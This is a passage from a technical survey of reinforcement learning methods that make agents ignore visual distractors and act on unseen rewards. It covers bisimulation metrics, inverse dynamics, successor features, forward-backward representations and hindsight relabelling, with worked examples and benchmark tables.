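The wall's colour affects neither the reward nor the box, so the distance between a red and a blue version of the same scene stays at zero. When the box positions differ, the rewards differ by 1, so each round sets the distance to 1 plus 0.9 times its previous value. An encoder that reproduced these distances would give each box position its own code and ignore the wall's colour.

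The best achievable returns from two states never differ by more than d. In the example, the best return is 10 with the box on the target and 9 with it off, because one push corrects the position. The metric gives 10 rather than 1 because it takes the maximum over all actions, including waiting forever with the box in the wrong place.

Exact calculation is also slow. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the worst-case time for a single Wasserstein distance grows as |S|³ log |S|, where |S| is the number of states. With 1,000 states, that is on the order of ten billion operations per distance, and every round requires a distance for each action and each of about half a million pairs of states.

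### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used an approximate version of the metric to train an image encoder. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats four steps:

1. Draw two stored experiences at random and encode their images as z₁ and z₂.
2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict the distribution of the next code in each case, P̂₁ and P̂₂.
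3. Adjust the encoder to reduce

loss = (‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂))²

4. Update the dynamics model and the policy, which receives codes instead of images.

The first term in the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. When the loss is zero, the distance between codes equals the difference in rewards plus the discounted distance between predicted next codes. This departs from the exact metric in three ways:

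- DBC compares the actions the agent took, not the worst case over all actions. In the example, a good policy waits when the box is on the target and pushes when it is off, so both states lead to the same place and the distance falls from 10 to 1.
- The rewards are single samples from stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy.
- The dynamics model predicts a bell curve for the next code, which gives W₂ a simple formula. If both curves have the same spread, W₂ is just the distance between their centres. One bell curve describes the outcome poorly if the box might either stop at the table's edge or fall off.

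Comparing images only under the actions the policy takes can undo the invariance. If a half-trained policy waits when the wall is red and pushes when it is blue, two images of the box on the target that differ only in wall colour lead to different box positions. The distance between the images is then no longer zero, and the encoder learns to keep the wall's colour. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that even an optimal policy does not guarantee a distance of zero.

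The metric also depends on the agent finding rewards. Until it does, every distance is zero, and the encoder may give all images the same code, which makes exploration harder. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) also describes the opposite failure, in which the codes keep growing. Later methods limit the size of the codes and add a second training task, such as predicting the agent's actions.

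Zhang and colleagues found DBC much more robust to video backgrounds than methods that learn by reconstructing the image. They also trained it to drive on a simulated highway, where it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. Later comparisons were less favourable to DBC.

### Keeping what the agent can control

An encoder can also learn without rewards which information to keep. An *inverse dynamics* model receives the encoder's codes for two successive images and predicts the action the agent took between them. The ducks give no information about the action, so the encoder can leave them out.

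An encoder trained to predict the action between two consecutive observations can leave out too much. Suppose an agent can step left, step right or stay still on a long path. The encoder could label the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The change in label always reveals the action, but every third position has the same label. Efroni and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting the whole sequence of actions that led to an image. If the image doesn't reveal which of two sequences the agent took, their method treats both as reaching the same place and keeps only one. They proved that the amount of data needed depends on the number of task states, not the number of noise states, as long as the task dynamics are almost deterministic. Other methods predict actions over a fixed number of steps, which can miss slower effects. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024)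 avoids choosing that number by building a bisimulation-style metric from controllability instead of reward.

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, use inverse dynamics in a world model that predicts future codes instead of future images. Of the 192 numbers in each code, 128 represent what the agent can control and 64 represent everything else. Training combines four objectives:

- Predict the next controllable part from the current one and the action, and the next uncontrollable part without the action.
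- Predict the action from two successive controllable parts.
- Train another network to predict the action from the uncontrollable parts, while training the encoder to make it fail.
- Spread the codes out, so that the encoder cannot give every image the same one.

The agent receives an image of the goal and plans actions that bring the controllable part of its encoding closer to that of the goal image.

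Byrd and colleagues compared their model with LeWM, which has neither the split nor inverse dynamics, and SMWM, which applies inverse dynamics to the whole code. In both training and testing, the distractors were two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table shows success rates.

| Task | LeWM, clean | LeWM, distractors | SMWM, clean | SMWM, distractors | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, distractors |
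|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach with a thin arm | 86% | 7% | 66% | 10% | 61% | 48% |
| Push a block | 96% | 1% | 83% | 86% | 78% | 87% |
| Move a cube | 74% | 42% | 84% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Move between two rooms | 87% | 33% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 95% |

Inverse dynamics accounts for most of the robustness to two rectangles, except on the reaching task, where the thin arm takes up few pixels. The split helped more when the scene contained more rectangles. With 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA pushed the block successfully in 57% of trials, compared with 27% for SMWM.

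CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM on two of the tasks without distractors. On the block task, it even did worse without distractors than with them. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the clean images contained nothing uncontrollable, so useful information filled the 64 spare numbers, which the planner ignores.

The cube task is a poor test of perception, because a built-in controller moves the arm and the planner needs only the goal image. Success did not change when the camera no longer showed the robot. In another task, the model controlled the joints directly and had to see the arm. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 3 cm of its goal in 53% of trials, compared with 38% for SMWM.

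### The goal the agent cannot move

Suppose a mark on the table shows where the box should go. The arm cannot move the mark, so it does not help to predict the arm's actions, and an encoder trained only on controllability may discard it even though the reward depends on it. If the mark is equally likely to be in any of four places, a policy without this information will choose the right one only a quarter of the time. CF-JEPA avoids this problem because its separate goal image shows the box in the right place.

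Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, keeps only information that the agent can control and that affects the reward. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticises this method because it tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that affect the reward. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the representation into four groups, one for each combination of whether the agent can control the information and whether it affects the reward. It predicts the reward from both reward-relevant groups, including the uncontrollable one. On tasks without distractors, it scored 14% higher than the pretrained world model it was built on.

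### Testing control by experiment

An agent can also be wrong about what it controls. Suppose a nearby machine shakes the arm and also moves the needle of a gauge. The needle's position then helps predict the arm's movements, even though the arm doesn't affect the needle.

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, test for control with an experiment. Their method works on a list of sensor readings rather than on images:

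1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps with smooth, wave-like actions, and another 80 with completely random actions.
2. For each reading, measure how much it typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
3. Keep the readings whose changes differ significantly between the two sets, after correcting for the number of tests.

Random actions break any link between the machine and the arm's commands, so the needle behaves the same way in both sets and the method discards it.

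The team added between 6 and 100 distracting readings to simulated control tasks. In 11 of 12 settings, a policy trained on the selected readings did about as well as one that received only the true ones. In a difficult reaching task with 6 true readings and 50 distractors, the policy trained on selected readings scored 929, while one that received every reading scored 12 and one that used readings selected by inverse dynamics scored 28. Selection was not always necessary. With 50 distractors, a walker with 24 true readings scored 902 without selection and 792 with it, but with 100 distractors it scored 414 without selection and 842 with it. In the three tasks where the team varied the number of distractors, the ratio of distractors to true readings predicted when a policy would fail without selection better than the number of distractors alone.

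The reaching task did not reveal the problem with goal markers because its readings give the target's position relative to the tip of the arm. That relative position changes as the arm moves. If the readings gave the target in fixed coordinates, the test would discard it. Random actions can also be dangerous on a real robot.

### Is measuring distances worth the trouble?

A third approach keeps whatever helps to predict the reward and the next code. DeepMDP, a method from 2019, adds two losses to ordinary reinforcement learning:

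reward loss = (R̂(z, a) − r)²
self-prediction loss = −log P̂(z′ | z, a)

If the code predicts the reward and the next code as well as the full observation would, images with the same code are bisimilar. The method is therefore aimed at the same equivalence as DBC, but it doesn't measure distances between pairs of states. The code also keeps the goal mark, because the reward depends on it. Predicting the next code is not enough on its own, because a constant code would be perfectly predictable.

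Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn a metric with DeepMDP and with SAC, which uses neither of these losses. They used 370 combinations of task and noise, including random numbers added to sensor readings and photographs or videos behind simulated robots. Besides return, they measured how well each encoder removed noise, using a *denoising factor*:

DF = (N − P)/(N + P)

P is the average distance between the codes of observations that share a task state but have different noise. N is the average distance between the codes of randomly chosen observations. If P is 1 and N is 3, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder has P = 0 and a factor of 1. A factor of 0 means that the encoder places observations with the same task state no closer together, on average, than randomly chosen ones.

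DBC had the worst overall results. SimSR, another metric method, did best with noisy sensor readings, and RAP did best with images. But SAC and DeepMDP were strong competitors, and most of SimSR's advantage came from two other components: self-prediction and *normalisation*, which keeps the numbers in the code on a consistent scale. Averaging Luo and colleagues' returns over six tasks with noisy sensor readings gives:

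| Method | Learns a metric | Uses self-prediction | Original version | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | No | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | 776 | 772 |

SimSR already normalises its codes in the original version. Once DeepMDP did so too, it performed about as well without learning a metric.

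A policy's behaviour affects which observations the encoder trains on, so Luo and colleagues also trained separate encoders on data from the same kind of SAC agent. Encoders trained only on a metric loss removed some noise, but less than encoders trained on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help further. This is good evidence against the approximate metrics in use, but not against bisimulation itself, which self-prediction also approximates when combined with rewards. The study covers simulated control tasks and methods built on SAC, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

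The study also found that greyscale videos, which many earlier papers used as distractors, were barely harder than a plain background, even for SAC. This casts doubt on their value as a test. Independent random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition.

Researchers are still developing metric methods. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds a bisimulation loss to a world model used for planning. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should compare such models with the same models trained without the metric loss.

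### Predicting as well as the full history

World models such as DreamerV3 usually learn by reconstructing each image from its code, so they have to store the background as well as the robot. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, replace reconstruction with a different objective. Their method, VIBES, maximises the average of

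Σ [log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − log q(z_t | full history) + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t)]

The last term rewards accurate predictions of the reward. The other two terms compare two predictions of the next code. The dynamics model p receives only the current code and action, while an adversary network q receives all past observations and actions. Suppose the code leaves out the speed of the box. Because q can infer the speed from earlier images, it might give the correct next code a probability of 0.8 when p gives it 0.2. The difference, log 0.2 − log 0.8 = −1.4, is a penalty that pushes the encoder to include the speed.

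Freed and colleagues proved that if perfect predictions are possible, the encoder that maximises this objective groups only bisimilar histories together. Their actual encoder adds noise to its codes, so it can only approximate this result. The objective does not force the encoder to discard anything, because a code that stored every detail of a video could predict the reward and itself perfectly well. The pressure to discard details comes from the code's fixed length and fixed amount of noise, which limit its capacity. Storing details of the wall therefore leaves less precision for the box.

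The table shows returns out of 1,000 on the Distracting Control Suite, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. In the reaching task, the goal appears at a random place in each episode.

| Method | Average over six tasks | Reaching task |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 |
| VIBES network with image reconstruction | 417 | 360 |
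| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

HRSSM is an earlier world model that also draws on bisimulation. Freed and colleagues suggest that many competing methods did badly on the reaching task because they emphasise what the agent can control and so underrepresent the goal. They did not test this explanation directly.

Without the adversary, VIBES trains its world model only to predict rewards and the next code. This version averaged 606, compared with 417 with reconstruction, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that self-prediction accounts for most of the benefit. The adversary added another 95 points on average but almost nothing on the reaching task. Reconstruction did better on a walking task, where the same network scored 639 with it and 574 with the full VIBES objective.

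### Can a larger model simply store everything?

Freed and colleagues also placed a simulated robot arm in front of real indoor scenes. Each episode used one of 88 scenes throughout. The last column of the table shows how often the most similar codes from other episodes came from the same scene. An encoder that ignored the background would score about 1%.

| Model | Learned parameters | Lift a cube | Turn a tap | Similar codes from the same scene |
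|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 million | 435 | 105 | – |
| VIBES | 3.3 million | 562 | 757 | 6–8% |
| DreamerV3, larger | 10.5 million | 607 | 851 | 41% |
| HRSSM | 11.0 million | 284 | 278 | – |

The larger DreamerV3 did at least as well as VIBES, but the differences were not statistically significant. DreamerV3's codes were organised largely by background, whereas VIBES's codes mostly grouped images with similar gripper and object positions. A policy can therefore succeed without a background-invariant code if the model has enough capacity to represent both the task and the background.

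Greater capacity did not always make up for a lack of invariance, though. The larger DreamerV3 averaged only 277 on the Distracting Control Suite. A still scene is relatively easy to store because the model can carry the same description from one step to the next, whereas a moving video requires new details in every frame. A much larger model might cope with this too, but Freed and colleagues did not test one. They also did not train VIBES and DreamerV3 at the same size, so the comparison does not show exactly how many parameters invariance saves. Keeping more information can be useful if the reward later changes, and *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) describes bisimulation as less suitable in that situation.

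Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer compact representations. Their example is the game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns after each step only whether it has moved closer to the goal. If the agent treats every history of moves and signals as a separate case, it will always meet new ones when it starts further away. But it can instead reduce its history to one of eight directions of travel, learn what to do for each direction near the goal, and then use the same behaviour from any distance. They also derive a limit on the return lost in such unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that fewer abstract states improve performance as long as they still contain what the agent needs. They assume that the agent already has a suitable way to group its histories,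 and do not explain how to learn one.

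## How can an agent act on a reward function it never saw in training?

An encoder that keeps only what matters for one reward may discard what the next reward depends on. For example, a robot arm that has only ever earned reward from a red box may have learned to ignore a blue one. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent instead starts by learning where its actions lead, without being given a task. As long as the dynamics stay the same, it can turn that knowledge into a policy as soon as someone specifies a reward.

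### Where a policy goes and what it earns there

A policy's return depends on which states it visits and how much reward it collects in each. In 1993 Peter Dayan separated the two with the *successor representation*, which lists how often a policy will visit each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t. For example, a policy might push the box from the first of three squares in a row to the third, one square per step, and leave it there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to the three squares are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. A reward of 1 per step on the third square gives a return of 8.1. If the reward moves to the second square, the same policy's return falls to 0.9, and the agent can calculate this without touching the box.

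Most problems have too many states for such a list. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto and colleagues therefore count features instead. A vector φ describes each step with d numbers, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The expected return from taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^t φ_t·w] = E[Σ γ^t φ_t]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The weights move outside the sum because they are the same at every step. The vector ψ contains the *successor features*, which depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on w. They satisfy ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)], so an agent can learn them the same way it learns values.

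Let the first feature be 1 when the box is on the left half of the table, and the second be 1 when it is near the front edge. With γ = 0.9, neither successor feature can exceed 10. Policy 1 has learned to keep the box on the left, and policy 2 has learned to bring it to the front. From one starting position, their successor features are ψ₁ = (10, 1) and ψ₂ = (2, 8).

| New reward | Weights w | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
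|---|---|---|---|
| Left and front are equally good | (0.5, 0.5) | 5.5 | 5 |
| Front is good, left is bad | (−1, 1) | −9 | 6 |

For a new reward, the agent needs only a new w to calculate which policy in the library is better. But the library may not contain the best policy for that reward. For example, a policy that takes the box to the front left corner might have ψ = (9, 7) and earn 8 under the first reward, well above 5.5.

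### Combining old policies

*Generalised policy improvement* often does better than picking one policy from the library. In every state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ_i(s, a)·w

The combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state, and can be better than all of them. For example, one policy sweeps crumbs off the left half of the table and then stops, while another does the same on the right. If the new reward values both halves, the combined policy clears one half, then switches to the other policy because continuing with the first would bring no more reward.

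It may still miss the corner policy because each comparison assumes the agent will take one new action and then follow a single old policy to the end. A plan that needs several new actions in a row can therefore look worthless at the first step.

Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards that are only roughly a weighted sum of the features. With exact successor features, it is

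loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) × (φ_max × min_i ‖w − w_i‖ + δ)

Policy i is optimal for weights w_i, φ_max is the greatest possible length of φ, and δ is the largest error in writing the reward as φ·w. Errors in the learned successor features add to the loss. In the example, φ_max is √2. For w = (0.99, 0.01), which is close to policy 1's weights of (1, 0), the loss is at most 0.4 out of a possible return of 10. For w = (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 20, which is more than the possible return and so guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees good results only on tasks very similar to the agent's training tasks.

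Someone also has to choose the features. Barreto and colleagues showed in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) that the rewards of the training tasks can serve as features, and that some guarantee still holds for rewards outside their span.

### One network for every set of weights

A library with one policy per task grows quickly. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (2018), Borsa, Barreto and colleagues instead train a single network ψ(s, a, w) that also takes the weights w as input. Its policy chooses the action that maximises ψ(s, a, w)·w. They draw w at random during training, so the network is trained on a different made-up task each time. For a real task, the agent needs a sample of states labelled with their rewards. Linear regression on this sample then finds the weights that best reproduce the reward,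 as described in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023).

The code for a policy and the weights of a task can also be separate inputs, as in *Robust Successor Features* (2026). The agent can then evaluate a policy meant for one task on another, so it can still use generalised policy improvement.

These *universal successor features* no longer need the library, but they still depend on φ. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) compared several ways of learning φ. Laplacian eigenfunctions, which vary slowly along the routes an agent can travel, worked well. Features from autoencoders, inverse dynamics and several other methods gave inconsistent results.

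### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier had already proposed a way to learn the features and the policies together, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It uses the *successor measure* M, which extends Dayan's list of visits to continuous states. For any region, M gives the discounted time a policy is expected to spend there after taking action a in state s. The method gives each policy a code z of d numbers and approximates M as a product:

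M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

The *forward* network F describes where policy z leads from the present state and action. The *backward* network B describes how an agent can reach s′. Both output d numbers, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data found at s′. Multiplying by the reward and adding over all states gives the value of the policy:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = E[r(s)B(s)]

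The reward function therefore affects the policy only through the d numbers in z_r. During training, policy z learns to take the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z. When z equals z_r, F(s, a, z)·z is the policy's own value for the new reward. The policy takes the best action according to its own values in every state, so it is optimal for that reward. For a reward earned only at one goal state, z_r points in the direction of B(goal).

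Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random z and a stored step from s to s′ under action a.
2. Draw another state s⁺ from anywhere in the data.
3. Find the action a′ that policy z would take in s′.
4. Adjust F and B to reduce

loss = (F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))² − 2F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

5. Adjust policy z towards actions with a higher F(s, a, z)·z.

F̄ and B̄ are slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes the predicted visits to s⁺ consistent from one step to the next, and the last term raises the predicted visits to s′, the state the agent reached. A further penalty keeps the outputs of B uncorrelated and on the same scale. Training uses no reward from a real task, although each random z amounts to an artificial reward.

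### What a finite code loses

If the product equals M exactly for every z, the policy for z_r is optimal for any bounded reward. In an environment with a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the state, this is achievable with d equal to the number of states. Practical codes are much shorter. With 104 states and d = 50, a reward function consists of 104 numbers and z_r of 50. There are therefore at least 54 independent ways to change the reward without changing z_r or the policy, even if the best behaviour changes. With a code this short, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of B's outputs, and only if F is accurate.

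Di Ventura and colleagues measured such losses in a four-room grid with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. Forward-backward representations had no error from forcing the reward into fixed features. Their error from the imperfect product of F and B shrank as d grew, but their error from learning F and B increased. For a fixed library of policies, the error from missing policies also increased with d, because more features allow more kinds of task. The total error was similar for all the methods.

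### How well do they work?

Touati and colleagues tested the methods on simulated robots, using data that exploration algorithms had collected without being given a task. With a good dataset, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning agents trained on each reward.

More recent comparisons include two alternatives. HILP places states in a space where distance reflects travel time, and TD-JEPA learns the features and their discounted future sums with a single objective. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, report returns for 16 tasks in ExORL, a benchmark built from such exploratory data. Averaging them over the four tasks for each body gives:

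| Body | HILP | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 738 | 809 | 768 |
| Running cheetah | 486 | 459 | 536 |
| Four-legged robot | 430 | 441 | 553 |
| Point in a maze | 500 | 662 | 357 |
| Average | 539 | 593 | 553 |

Forward-backward representations had the highest average, but TD-JEPA did better on two of the four bodies, so a method's rank depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

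Handling objects is much harder. In the same study's tests on OGBench, a benchmark of long tasks with sparse rewards, agents using forward-backward representations steered a simulated ant through a medium-sized maze in up to 95% of trials. They succeeded in 31% of trials with one cube to move, and in none with two cubes or a 3×3 puzzle.

### From simulated humanoids to real robots

Researchers call an agent a *behavioural foundation model* if it can produce policies for a broad family of rewards without further training. A well-known example is Meta Motivo, from Meta, which controls a simulated humanoid with a 358-dimensional state and 69-dimensional actions. Few of the movements this body can make are useful, so training keeps the policies close to recorded human movement.

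A user can prompt Meta Motivo with a reward, a pose or a movement. To follow a recorded movement, the program averages B over the next few frames at each step and uses the result as z. BFM-Zero (2025) applies similar ideas to a real humanoid robot and also depends on motion recordings.

Four-legged robots have no comparable collection of recordings. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that without one, trying out random codes in simulation produced less and less varied data and a robot that dragged its feet. Their method, FB-MEBE, makes the robot seek out what it has rarely done:

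1. Fit a model of how common each kind of movement is in the data so far.
2. Pick a stored state s, favouring rare ones. A state with a tenth of the density gets a hundred times the weight.
3. Set z = B(s), run that policy and store what happens. One time in five, use a random z instead.
4. Train F, B and the policies on all the data, with an extra term that discourages unnatural movement.

Adding the extra term without the new exploration stopped the foot-dragging but made the data even less varied, perhaps because standing still scored well. The full method had the highest average return on 17 simulated tasks that involved walking at a given speed and direction. On body-tilting tasks, it roughly matched the best alternative, doing better at large angles and worse at small ones.

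Hu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot without further training. A joystick set the desired speed, tilt and height, and the program turned these into a reward and then into z. The robot could combine commands, such as walking forward with its body pitched at 15°. This shows that the approach can work on hardware, but Hu and colleagues give no success rates. The designers had also specified which quantities the robot should vary, such as forward and sideways speed, and the test tasks measured the same quantities, so the new rewards were for a familiar kind of task.

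### Actions missing from the data

When forward-backward training uses a fixed dataset, policy z in step 3 may choose an action a′ that was never tried in state s′. The value of that action is a guess, and because the policy selects the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to select actions whose values are overestimated.

Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that as the data became smaller and less varied, predicted values went up while actual returns stayed low. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward action from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two goals. The ordinary method reached neither. A conservative version, which lowers the value of actions that are not in the data, reached both.

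Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found another symptom, which was that the learned product F·B was often negative even though visits to a state can't be. Their method, BREEZE, avoids unseen actions when it calculates the next state's value. It estimates something close to the highest value among the actions in the data by penalising underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. If two equally common actions are worth 2 and 10, the estimate is 9.92. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. It learns to imitate the data, with more weight on the better actions. BREEZE also uses larger attention-based networks for F and B.

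Averaging Zheng and colleagues' scores over three simulated robots and four datasets gives:

| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 steps from each |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 366 | 193 |
| Conservative, lower values | 341 | 211 |
| Conservative, fewer predicted visits | 368 | 198 |
| HILP | 413 | – |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

The conservative versions helped only with the small datasets, which fits Jeen's finding that their advantage grows as data become scarcer. BREEZE kept 70% of its score on the small datasets, compared with 53% for the ordinary method. HILP did better than BREEZE in 3 of the 12 full-data comparisons. Each full-data score is the best that the method reached at any point in training, and a user without test rewards would not know when to stop training to get it. BREEZE also takes more computation to choose each action.

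A simpler option is to learn M only for the behaviour that produced the data. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents this as one-step forward-backward learning. For a new reward, the agent takes the action with the highest value under the old behaviour. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that this improves on the old behaviour just once, so it does not guarantee an optimal policy. For example, if the crumb-sweeping arm rarely crosses from left to right under the old behaviour, the value of crossing looks low, even though a better policy would gain from it.

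### Practising the wrong tasks

Drawing z at random spreads practice over every direction in the code space, including many in which no behaviour makes a difference. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, calculate how much the returns of different policies vary on a random task of length 1. On average, the variance is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

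The λs measure how much the policies' total discounted features vary in each direction. If they add up to 5, the variance is 0.1 with d = 50 but only 0.005 with d = 1,000. At the lower variance, good and bad policies earn almost the same, so learning errors can easily hide the difference.

Bendib and colleagues draw practice tasks from the data instead. They take a segment of a stored trajectory, add up its discounted features and scale the sum to length 1. The resulting vector z encodes the task that gives this segment the highest reward. They fit a probability distribution to many such codes and sample tasks from it during training.

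Across three simulated robots and several ways of learning the features, this raised scores by 20% on average. It did better than random tasks in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equally well in the other two. With 750 or more dimensions, methods that used random tasks nearly failed on two of the robots, while the new version stayed fairly stable. Adding random tasks back generally made results worse.

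The experiments are more convincing than the formula. Hu and colleagues say that codes usually have length √d, which would cancel the division by d. The method also gives the agent little practice at rare behaviours, even useful ones, and all the tests involved locomotion.

### Picking the wrong code

A model may contain a good policy for a new reward, but z_r may not select it. z_r is the average E[r(s)B(s)], which gives most weight to states that are common in the data. If the reward depends on the edge of the table and nearly all the data come from the middle, z_r can represent the reward badly at the edge.

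Asadulaev and colleagues leave the networks unchanged and search for a better z, starting from z_r. For each candidate, they use F and B to estimate a weight for each state, which is how often the policy would visit it divided by how often it appears in the data. Suppose 90% of the data come from the middle, where the reward is 0, and 10% from the edge, where it is 1. If a policy spends half its time at each, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for the middle and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the edge. The weighted average reward over the data is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5, which matches the policy's actual reward per step. The search tries to increase this estimate while penalising extreme weights and values of z far from z_r.

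The average ExORL return rose about 6%, from 593 to 627. On OGBench, the success rate hardly changed (45% to 47%). The estimate relies on the same F and B as the original policy, so it cannot correct large errors in them. LoLA, which searches for z by running trials in the environment, averaged 617 on ExORL.

Noisy sensors can also lead the agent to the wrong code. Jeen found that noise in the input to B made the agent misidentify the task, while noise in the input to F and the policy made it misjudge its state. Jeen addresses both problems by giving these networks memory.

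### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some aims can't be expressed as a reward function. Suppose a robot arm should put half the boxes in each of two bins. Under a reward that favours one bin, the best policy puts every box there. If the reward is equal for both bins, an even split scores no higher than any other. Exploring a room evenly and imitating someone who acts partly at random raise the same difficulty, because success depends on the whole distribution of visits.

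*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for randomness during training. The length of the code z now controls how random the policy is, from completely random at length 0 to almost deterministic near length 1. To pursue a new objective, the method draws 1,024 codes, uses a separate generative model to predict which states each policy would visit, and keeps the code with the best predicted result.

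The test used a simple environment where one action determines where the agent stays. Both methods in the table use the generative model, and higher scores are better.

| Objective | Forward-backward | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitate a partly random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Explore evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Earn reward within a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Do well under uncertainty | 0.79 | 0.96 |

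The result for the constraint varied widely across three training runs. On more complex simulated robots, the soft version also explored more evenly, and it matched ordinary forward-backward representations on standard rewards when the policies were only slightly random.

Bagatella and colleagues proved that for any differentiable objective, some code gives a policy as close to optimal as desired. The proof requires codes of unlimited dimension and does not show that a search will find the right one. Codes with more dimensions make more policies available but also make the search harder, because 1,024 random draws cover a smaller share of the possible codes.

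## How far do goals, instructions and a few trials carry a policy to new tasks?

Writing a reward function takes expertise, so a person with a robot would often rather show it the finished result, tell it what to do, or let it try a few times.

### A goal as an input

A *goal-conditioned* policy receives a goal g along with the state. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single network V(s, g) to estimate the return from any state s for any goal g. A network that has learned to value goals at squares 3 and 5 of a row can make a reasonable estimate for a goal at square 4.

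Reward is scarce when the agent receives it only at the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by changing the goal after the attempt. Suppose the box starts on square 1, the goal is square 5, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The arm pushes the box only twice, moving it to square 3.

| Stored step | Reward if the goal is square 5 | Reward if the goal is square 3 |
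|---|---|---|
| Push from square 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Push from square 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 |

The attempt earns no reward under the original goal, but with the new label the agent learns from it that a push from square 2 is worth 1 and, for γ = 0.9, a push from square 1 is worth 0.9. Relabelling is valid because the box moves the same way whatever the goal is. In a test where the agent had to flip bits one at a time to match a target string, ordinary DQN failed on strings longer than 13 bits. DQN with relabelling solved strings of 50 bits, which have about 10^15 possible values.

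Relabelling can make an action that reached a goal by luck look reliable. Suppose a hard push reaches square 3 one time in ten and otherwise knocks the box off the table. If training uses only goals that the box reached, every hard push labelled "square 3" is a success, and the estimated value approaches 1 instead of 0.1. Keeping some attempts with their original goals reduces the error.

Unseen combinations of start and goal are a harder problem. Suppose some recordings show the box moving from the left edge to the centre, and others show it moving from the centre to the right edge. Relabelling goals within a single recording cannot produce an example of the box moving from the left edge to the right. The Bellman equation can join the two halves by passing the value of the centre back to the left edge, but only if training also draws goals from other recordings. The network then has to learn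 from its own estimates for start-goal pairs it has never seen, and errors can accumulate.

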